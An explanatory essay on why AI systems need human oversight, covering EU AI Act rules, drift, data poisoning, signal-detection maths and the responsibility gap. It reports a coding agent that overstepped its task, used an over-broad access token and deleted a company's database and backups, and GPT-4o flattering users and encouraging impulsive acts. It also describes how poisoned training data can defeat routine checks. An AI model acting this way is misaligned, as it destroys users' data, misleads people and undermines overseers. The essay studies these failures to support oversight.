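# Why AI systems need human oversight: malfunctions, data poisoning and responsibility

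## What human oversight is and the two reasons given for it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene when its behaviour creates a risk. For example, several people with quite different jobs oversee a hospital tool that checks head scans for bleeding.

The tool highlights regions in computed tomography (CT) scans that may contain fresh blood and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. It can also move a suspicious scan up the radiologist's queue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital might oversee such a tool. The scenario is illustrative and does not describe any particular hospital. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

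The radiologist who writes the report works most closely with the tool and compares its output with the image, the patient's earlier scans and the clinical notes. If the output conflicts with any of these, the radiologist can look again at the highlighted region, ask a colleague, or override the tool. Disagreements are most likely when the patient moved during the scan, had recent surgery, or has calcium deposits that confuse the reading, because the tool is known to be weak in these cases. A missed bleed can delay a referral to a neurosurgeon, and a false alarm can lead to treatment the patient does not need.

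Other people watch the tool across many patients, since a slow decline in accuracy will not show up in any single scan. A senior radiologist audits past decisions, and a clinical safety officer checks weekly or monthly how often the tool raises an alert, where radiologists most often override it, and whether anything changed after a software update. If a pattern looks dangerous, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Compliance officers and regulators are further removed from daily use, but they can demand retraining or withdraw approval.

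The radiologist in this scenario both uses the tool and oversees it. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe roles rather than individuals, and one person may fill two of them.

### A working definition

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it.

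*Deliberate* means that somebody has assigned a person to the job, trained them for it and given the job a place in the organisation. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result has done something useful, but the hospital cannot count on that happening again.

*Distributed* means that the work is often spread over several people, ranks and organisations. Gaube and colleagues sort these into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Spreading the work can make it unclear who is responsible, and when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found this risk between its two formally designated overseers.

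*Monitoring* means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. *Intervening* means acting on the result. Interventions range from correcting one report to redesigning the system, and intervening requires understanding when to act and having the power to do so.

*Effective* is the most demanding of the five. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition:

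- In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- In *error detection*, a person picks out the faulty outputs and decides whether to override them.
- In *synergy*, a person corrects the faulty outputs and leaves the sound ones alone, to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

A radiologist who catches every bleed the AI misses but also overrules many of its correct readings has achieved error detection but may not have achieved synergy. Under this definition, effectiveness is therefore something to measure. A hospital can have a named overseer, a dashboard and a written procedure even if its oversight prevents nothing.

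Other sources define the scope of oversight differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on real-time work in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person watching a live system can still step in before the output takes effect. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It reserves "control" for operational measures that act before or during use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for review after the fact or for governance. By these definitions, a radiologist who overrides a reading on the spot is exercising control, and the senior radiologist's audit is oversight. Gaube and colleagues' definition covers both real-time intervention and later review, as does the EU law described below.

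### How closely a person is involved

People can be more or less closely involved in an AI system's decisions. The European Commission, presenting its expert group's ethics guidelines on AI, lists three arrangements whose names have since become standard: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

In the simplest version, a person *in the loop* approves each output before it has any effect. A person *on the loop* supervises the system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. A person *in command* decides whether an organisation uses the system and for what purposes, and does not need to check individual outputs.

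One device can involve all three. Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, in which a pump adjusts the background dose based on continuous glucose readings, often while the patient sleeps. The patient is on the loop for that dose because alarms sound when glucose runs too high or too low, and the patient can suspend the automation at any time. For mealtime doses, the pump recommends an amount and the patient accepts or changes it. The clinicians who prescribe and configure the pump decide whether the patient has an automated system.

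The labels are widely used, but their definitions vary. The online text *Human Agency and Oversight* describes "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision. This is weaker than approving every decision, since a person who can intervene may seldom do so. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) extends "on the loop" to include intervention while engineers are still designing the system. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a product keeps "a human in the loop" unless they also know what that person sees, how long they have to act and what they may change.

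### Proper functioning and responsibility

Authors often give control and accountability together as reasons for human oversight. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), for example, describes the aim as ensuring that people "remain in control of, and accountable for, AI systems". But the two reasons are different, and each needs its own argument.

The argument from proper functioning is that AI systems malfunction and someone has to notice when they do. A malfunction is any behaviour that departs from the system's purpose, whether by accident or because of an attacker. Many accidents are ordinary, such as a server losing power or a hospital buying a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those its AI tool learned from. Accuracy can also fall because the world or the inputs have changed since training, which engineers call drift.

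The same category includes attacks such as data poisoning, which means deliberately altering or adding data that an AI system learns from so that the system behaves wrongly. For example, an attacker might add scans that show bleeding, but are labelled "normal", to the tool's training data.

A miss that an attacker arranged can look the same to a radiologist as an ordinary one, since in both cases there is blood on the scan and the tool has not flagged it. But an attacker can choose which cases go wrong, including cases that routine checks rarely cover, so oversight that works against ordinary faults may not work against planted ones.

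In both situations, an overseer usually needs more information than the output alone. An explanation is any account of why a system gave an output, such as a highlighted image, a list of influential training examples or written reasoning. The coloured overlay on the head scan is an explanation that a radiologist may use to judge whether the tool reacted to blood or to something else.

The argument from responsibility concerns what happens after a failure. Suppose the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist signs the report and the patient dies. The family will want to know who should have acted differently, and no software can give them a satisfactory answer. On this view, a person must be responsible for the decision, whether or not their involvement makes it more accurate.

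Not just any person will do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection to the event, sufficient knowledge of the situation and a degree of autonomy. These closely resemble what an overseer needs in order to do the job at all. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an effective overseer must have:

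- the means to intervene;
- enough knowledge to recognise and mitigate risks;
- self-control, which fatigue or drink would undermine;
- the motivation to do the job properly.

The overlap helps anyone who designs such a role, because an overseer with real power and knowledge is better able to catch faults and can fairly be held to account.

One argument can still hold where the other is weak. If a trial found that the tool alone missed fewer bleeds than the tool and a radiologist together, the argument from proper functioning would lose most of its force for that task. The argument from responsibility would stand, because the next patient's family would still want someone to answer for any harm. If a hospital named a responsible doctor but allowed that doctor ten seconds per scan, it would have someone to blame but hardly any safeguard. Evidence about how many errors people catch is directly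 relevant to proper functioning, and less directly to responsibility, where it shows whether the person who must answer had a fair chance of preventing the harm.

Definitions of success also differ on this point. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces harm. The EDPS also counts improvements in the accountability of decisions, so an oversight arrangement could do well by that standard partly by making clear who is responsible for what.

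### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because human involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The law firm Arthur Cox highlights this point in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

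Article 14 deals with oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider must enable the people whom the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns to oversight:

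- to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it;
- to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
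- to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

All five are abilities that the provider must supply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not specify how many faults an overseer must catch, and it generally does not require anyone to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

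Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. These attempts include data poisoning, in which attackers try to manipulate the training data set. Where appropriate, technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks.

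Article 15 treats data poisoning as a problem for technical measures, and Article 14 does not mention it. But the overseer's duty to look out for anomalies has no exception for those caused by an attacker, so it also covers poisoned outputs that the technical measures miss. Article 14 does not mention responsibility either. Its stated aim is to reduce risk, which matches the argument from proper functioning.

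Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into the regulated products of Annex I. The National Law Review counts medical devices among the products with the later date, so that date would apply to a high-risk head-scan tool.

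The same Regulation also loosens the duties in other ways. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may limit how several requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, apply in those cases. Systems already on the market also get a grace period. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a head-scan tool in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting either article, as long as the design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

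## The first position: people must watch because AI systems fail in unforeseen ways

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to detect "unexpected performance", and the strongest version of the argument from proper functioning starts from the word "unexpected". To write an automated test, an engineer has to decide in advance what a wrong result would look like. The test may compare the system's answers with a list of correct ones, or raise an alert when a number leaves its usual range. Either way, it covers only the faults the engineer thought of. A radiologist who sees the outline of a kidney drawn around a piece of bowel knows at once that the outline is wrong, even if nobody wrote a rule for that error.

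Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe this limit at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group whose 17 in-house radiology algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week on average. They separate technical failures from algorithmic ones. In a technical failure, the program produces no result, perhaps because a computer ran out of memory, and software emails the technical staff. In an algorithmic failure, the program finishes normally but its result is useless for diagnosis, for example because it marked a region in the wrong place. Cook and colleagues say a person is needed to find these algorithmic failures.

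This position holds that some faults will always be new, and that a knowledgeable person has the best chance of recognising a new one. People can do this at least some of the time, since *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* points to studies in which operators identified errors by automated systems, though how reliably they do it is a separate question. The position still allows that software is better at some kinds of monitoring, such as noticing missing results. At the Mayo Clinic, an automatic weekly email and a control chart once showed that the weekly runs of two algorithms had dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the text label attached to the scans, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves, which delayed their work.

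### How AI systems malfunction by accident

Drift can have ordinary causes. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) gives examples from hospitals: a disease becomes more or less common, a new treatment guideline comes in, or a laboratory switches to different hardware.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, measured the effect of data shifts on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the numbers of two common blood tests fell, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died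 than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Software found these shifts. Subasri and colleagues replayed the hospital records as though the model were in use, and a statistical test compared recent patients with earlier ones without waiting to learn who had died. The case for human watching is therefore probably weaker for drift than for any other malfunction. Human judgement was still involved, because the result depended on how the researchers set up the test. A comparison covering the whole pandemic showed no shift, while two-week windows revealed one in April 2020. Human expectations can also mislead. Two of the hospitals moved to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, which seemed likely to cause a shift, but none followed.

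AI systems can also fail when they receive inputs unlike their training data. One Mayo Clinic algorithm outlines arteries in the neck and brain so that specialists can turn scans into three-dimensional images. It was trained only on images from conventional CT scanners. When the clinic began using photon-counting scanners, which often produce larger images with thinner slices, the algorithm frequently produced no output. Specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, and the median time per case rose from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one at a time, and each seemed to be an isolated problem until the 2024 annual review combined the reports and traced the failures to image size and slice thickness. The clinic then stopped sending such images to the algorithm while it developed a new model.

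An AI tool can miss something and still return an ordinary-looking result, which is harder to notice than a missing result. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* (2025) tested a commercial tool on a phantom, a physical stand-in for a patient, with aneurysms in three brain arteries. The researchers varied the radiation dose and the way the scanner's software built the image. The tool marked one aneurysm in 92.9% of cases, the second in 74.6% and the third in only 2.4%, possibly because its training data included few aneurysms in that artery. Neuroradiologists reported that all three were visible at every dose above 2 milligray, though finding an aneurysm during a busy shift may be harder than confirming that one is visible. A hospital relying on the tool alone could have missed an aneurysm.

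Software faults are errors in the program itself. In April 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because a defect could allow a car to slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, where one of the cars had entered an impassable flooded road. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Software faults are hard to distinguish from unfamiliar inputs in these cases, because cars also seldom encounter floods and hand signals.

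Language models also give confident false answers, which engineers call hallucinations. A chatbot asked for a legal precedent may supply the name and date of a case that no court ever heard. The program finishes normally and the sentence reads well, so a reader has to know the law or look up the case to catch the error. Companies test for this, but a test works as a safeguard only if somebody acts on the result. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it had used its hallucination tests more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

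A false assumption does more damage when the system can act on it. AI agents use software tools to carry out tasks such as editing files or calling online services. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental firms could not find the records of customers arriving to collect their cars.

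Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by itself, using an access token that Crane's company had meant for a limited purpose but that in practice gave broad powers over the company's cloud storage. A single command deleted a storage volume that also held the backups, and the cloud service did not ask for confirmation. The agent later produced text attributing the deletion to assumptions it had not checked, but this is weak evidence of the cause because it is the output of a language model.

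### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The answers flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI has described what each of its checks found before the launch.

Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and those users seemed to like it. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The only negative evidence came from "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before its release.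 Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the favourable results and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Staff therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the fault and about five to remove it.

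OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

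The case supports the first position, but only for some kinds of human involvement. Users' approval in the A/B test helped get the update released. The expert testers, who unlike the users knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, did give a warning, but it was vague. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserves.

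OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committing to block launches on qualitative grounds, even when the A/B results look good. The tests show how people and software can divide the work. Once somebody has noticed a new kind of fault, engineers can write a test for it, and software can then check whether it recurs.

### Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

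A few months later, in early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to complain that its answers had become worse. The company's measures had not yet detected the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the next one was likely to go there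 too.

The other two faults came from software changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. The other affected how Claude chooses its next word. The model calculates a probability for each candidate, and a fast approximate method then picks the most probable ones. Under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results. Engineers had installed a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it had also been hiding this fault. They removed it in August because they believed they had solved the underlying cause. Even then, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

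Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and its engineers made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The early complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

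The first repair came on 2 September, and a fix for the misrouted requests followed on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on 17 September.

Users noticed the problem first, but they were not overseers in Gaube and colleagues' sense, since nobody had assigned them to the task. Each user saw only a few poor answers and could not know whether they were bad luck. Recognising a fault required combining many complaints and comparing them with a record of recent changes, which only Anthropic's engineers could do. The case is good evidence that people notice things no test checks for. It also shows that this process can be slow, because turning individual observations into a diagnosis took weeks. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added tests for unexpected characters,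 and it planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Monitoring as signal detection

In both cases, somebody had to decide whether a few odd answers meant that something was wrong. Psychologists study such decisions with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to overseers. The paper distinguishes an overseer's sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of apparent evidence. Its account covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but an overseer looking for unfairness first needs a standard of fairness.

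Two numbers describe how an overseer performs. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs flagged by mistake. A high hit rate alone doesn't show skill, because an overseer who flagged every output would have a hit rate of 100%.

Simple accuracy can mislead too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of people picking out faces they have seen before from a mixture of old and new ones. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second only 74%, yet both are equally good at telling old faces from new, because the second person's lower score comes from saying "old" much more readily.

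The usual measure of sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), separates the two effects:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d' of zero means that a person cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and higher values mean that the two are easier to tell apart. The formula assumes that the evidence for each kind of output follows a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width.

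Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are faulty, and its overseer has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Since z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, d' is about 2.2, slightly better than the people in the face test. The overseer catches 70 of the 100 faults. But it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound outputs, or 495, so only 12% of its 565 flags are right.

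If the overseer overrode every flagged output, they would make about seven needless overrides for each fault they caught. The policy would therefore be worthwhile only if a missed fault did at least about seven times as much harm as a needless override. A missed brain haemorrhage may well do more harm than that, but a badly sorted email probably doesn't. Having a person check each flagged output would usually be better than overriding it automatically, though the checking would take work.

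An overseer with the same sensitivity could choose to flag more or fewer outputs. The table shows what would happen to the same 10,000.

| How readily the overseer flags | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Faults missed | Sound outputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 44% | 1% | 56 | 99 | 31% |
| As in the example | 70% | 5% | 30 | 495 | 12% |
| On slight suspicion | 90% | 18.7% | 10 | about 1,850 | 5% |

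Telling the overseer to "be more careful" might only move them down the table. An overseer who moves from the middle row to the bottom one catches 20 more faults but also raises roughly 1,360 more false alarms, or 68 for each extra fault. To catch more faults and raise fewer false alarms, the overseer needs greater sensitivity, which might come from better information, more training or more time.

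As the AI system improves, a smaller share of the overseer's flags will also be right, because there are fewer faults to find. If only 0.1% of the outputs were faulty, the same overseer would catch seven faults and raise about 500 false alarms, so between 1% and 2% of the flags would be right.

### What a second checker adds

An organisation could add a second checker. If the second is as good as the first and the two err independently, the second will catch 70% of the 30 faults the first missed, leaving 9. But if either checker can flag an output, together they will also flag about 965 sound ones, nearly twice as many as before. Requiring both to agree would reduce the false alarms to about 25 but leave 51 faults uncaught.

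This result depends on the two checkers making mistakes independently. If both find the same cases hard, the second may catch almost none of the 30. Two radiologists who see the same blurred scan with the same AI overlay are likely to make related mistakes. A second AI model trained on the same data may share the first one's weaknesses, including any that an attacker planted in the data.

A person can be less accurate than the automated checks and still be worth having, provided they make different mistakes. This is a better argument for the first position than the claim that people are good at spotting mistakes. OpenAI's expert testers were useful because they judged the model by something its evaluations did not measure. A radiologist with the patient's notes and earlier scans has evidence that an image-reading tool may lack. An overseer who only glances at the AI's output and agrees with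 it adds very little, however well qualified.

### Three layers of oversight and what overseers need

The arithmetic above applies to one overseer judging one output at a time, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. The overseer tries to halt, change or override an output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people such as developers look at behaviour across many outputs, and they can retrain the system or change the work around it. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties.

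The layers need to exchange information because a fault noticed in one may only be fixable in another. The Mayo Clinic's imaging specialists could work around each missing artery outline, but only the annual review revealed the cause.

Removing people from the real-time layer can therefore weaken the systemic one. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers what would happen in the United Kingdom if AI tools reported on normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals would lose their discrepancy audits, a traditional check on report quality, because no radiologist would take part in the reporting. Waiting for staff to report harm would probably not be enough, since they report few of the incidents involving medical devices. To replace the audits, radiologists could read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

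Random checks work well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If 1% of the AI's reports were wrong and the radiologist recognised every error, checking 300 random reports would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one report in 10,000 were wrong, the radiologist would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. A rare fault with a recognisable cause, such as a new scanner, is easier to find by checking the cases most likely to be affected.

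Assigning people to each layer is not enough. Gaube and colleagues set out three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Anthropic had trouble with all three. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could examine, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback, and when complaints rose sharply, nobody at first linked them to the traffic change.

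To intervene, the overseer must be able and willing to act, and a suitable intervention must be feasible. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off, but their doubts did not stop the launch.

At PocketOS, nobody could feasibly have intervened once the agent had sent its command. Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice a deletion, understand it and stop it, so even a skilled overseer watching the screen would probably have been too late. A confirmation step would have let a person refuse that command. An access token limited to its intended purpose could have prevented the deletion even with nobody watching.

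## The second position: a person must be answerable for what an AI system does

According to the second position, whenever an AI system causes harm, there must be a person who can explain the harm and put it right, and whom the victims can fairly blame if it was that person's fault. A narrower access token might have saved PocketOS's data without anyone monitoring the system. But if the data had been lost anyway, the rental firms would still have wanted someone to explain the loss and remedy it.

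Any company can name an employee as responsible for an AI system, but it is harder to find someone who had enough control over the system to be fairly blamed for what it does.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its manufacturer specified; otherwise the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Both judgements rest on the principle that responsibility requires control. A person has control if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from.

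Sometimes nobody has control over what a machine does. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost.

He then changes the example. The vehicle now steers itself and learns from its own camera images which ground is easy to cross, and again it falls into a hole. The technician gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using images it had stored after landing. Matthias expects such cases to multiply, for five reasons:

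1. Programmers are losing control over what they make. The author of a conventional program can inspect every line, but the developer of a neural network has only a large set of numerical weights, and has to test the network to find out what it has learned.
2. A machine's behaviour depends less on its original program and more on the people and surroundings it encounters.
3. Useful machines have to keep learning while they are in use. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
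4. In a growing number of situations no human expert can supervise the machine, because it has information the expert lacks, because it works too fast, or because an expert would cost too much.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, since simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as automated diagnosis or traffic control.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. He calls this the responsibility gap. Giving up the machines would avoid the gap, but he thinks that most people would refuse and that blaming someone who lacked control would be unjust.

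Matthias's claim about supervision directly challenges human oversight. One of his cases is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas with no senior pathologist. An expert who checked each diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but Matthias points out that the program exists because no such expert is available. This is a good argument about the rural clinic but a poor one about the hospital with the head-scan tool, because a radiologist there reads the scan anyway.

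His claim about learning does not fit every product either. If a vendor stops training its model before selling it, the model does not learn on the ward, although its workings may still be obscure and its accuracy may drift. The argument is therefore most convincing for systems that adapt during use or act faster than people can follow.

### Meaningful human control

One response to the gap came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but they had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes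 on controls very little.

Their account adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can stop it from being the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, which leads them to two conditions, tracking and tracing. The head-scan tool can illustrate both.

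*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour follows the moral reasons of the relevant people and the facts those reasons depend on. Doctors want to treat bleeding quickly and to spare other patients needless treatment. The tool tracks these reasons if it flags a scan that shows blood and would not have flagged the same scan without the blood.

Good results alone do not establish this. Suppose the tool had learned to flag scans that carried a mark left by the emergency department's scanner, because scans from that department usually show bleeding. It would do well until the hospital used that scanner for routine patients. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Tracking also requires the tool's behaviour to change accordingly if the doctors decide to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer bleeds.

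*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. A radiologist would meet this condition if they knew that the tool is less reliable when patients move during a scan and accepted responsibility for the report.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the vendor's engineers know the tool's weaknesses but assume that radiologists will answer for the reports, and the radiologists accept that duty but overrate the tool, then nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure with programmers and military commanders, and regard it as a responsibility gap.

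The responsible person does not have to be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, responsibility in a hospital might lie with a manager who introduced the tool knowing that radiologists would have no time to check it. Users also have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

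This account makes Matthias's problem easier to solve. Matthias looks for someone who could have predicted the machine's behaviour, whereas tracing requires only someone who understood the system well enough and accepted responsibility for it. Organisations must still ensure that such a person exists, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that today's military commanders qualify. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to judge how accurate it was, whether it could obey the laws of war in that location, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time.

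Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has such control, and is culpable because of it.

### What human control is for

Governments now endorse the general principle. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, reports Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. The first of the statement's four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

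That first guardrail belongs to the argument from proper functioning. A rejected job applicant could not learn from it whom to hold responsible. "Control" can serve at least five purposes, and they do not all require a person in the same place.

| Purpose | What human control should achieve | Where it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Fewer or less serious mistakes | Wherever evidence shows that a person reduces harm most |
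| Responsibility and accountability | Someone can answer for harm | At any of several stages, if the assignment is clear |
| Morality and dignity | A machine does not decide alone on matters such as killing | At the final decision |
| Consent and democratic participation | People can understand and challenge decisions about them | Partly among those affected, such as prisoners seeking parole |
| Institutional stability | The public trusts the institution | Where the public can see it |

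The last purpose is the least comfortable, because the appearance of control may be enough to serve it. For example, a back-up driver might reassure pedestrians even if they didn't make a self-driving car any safer.

Responsibility also comes in more than one form. Under strict liability, the law can make the owner of a car liable for damage without proof of fault. An injured pedestrian would then receive compensation even if no one had been overseeing the car. But strict liability does not show that the owner did anything wrong, so it does not satisfy someone who wants to know who was to blame.

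### When the safest arrangement leaves nobody to blame

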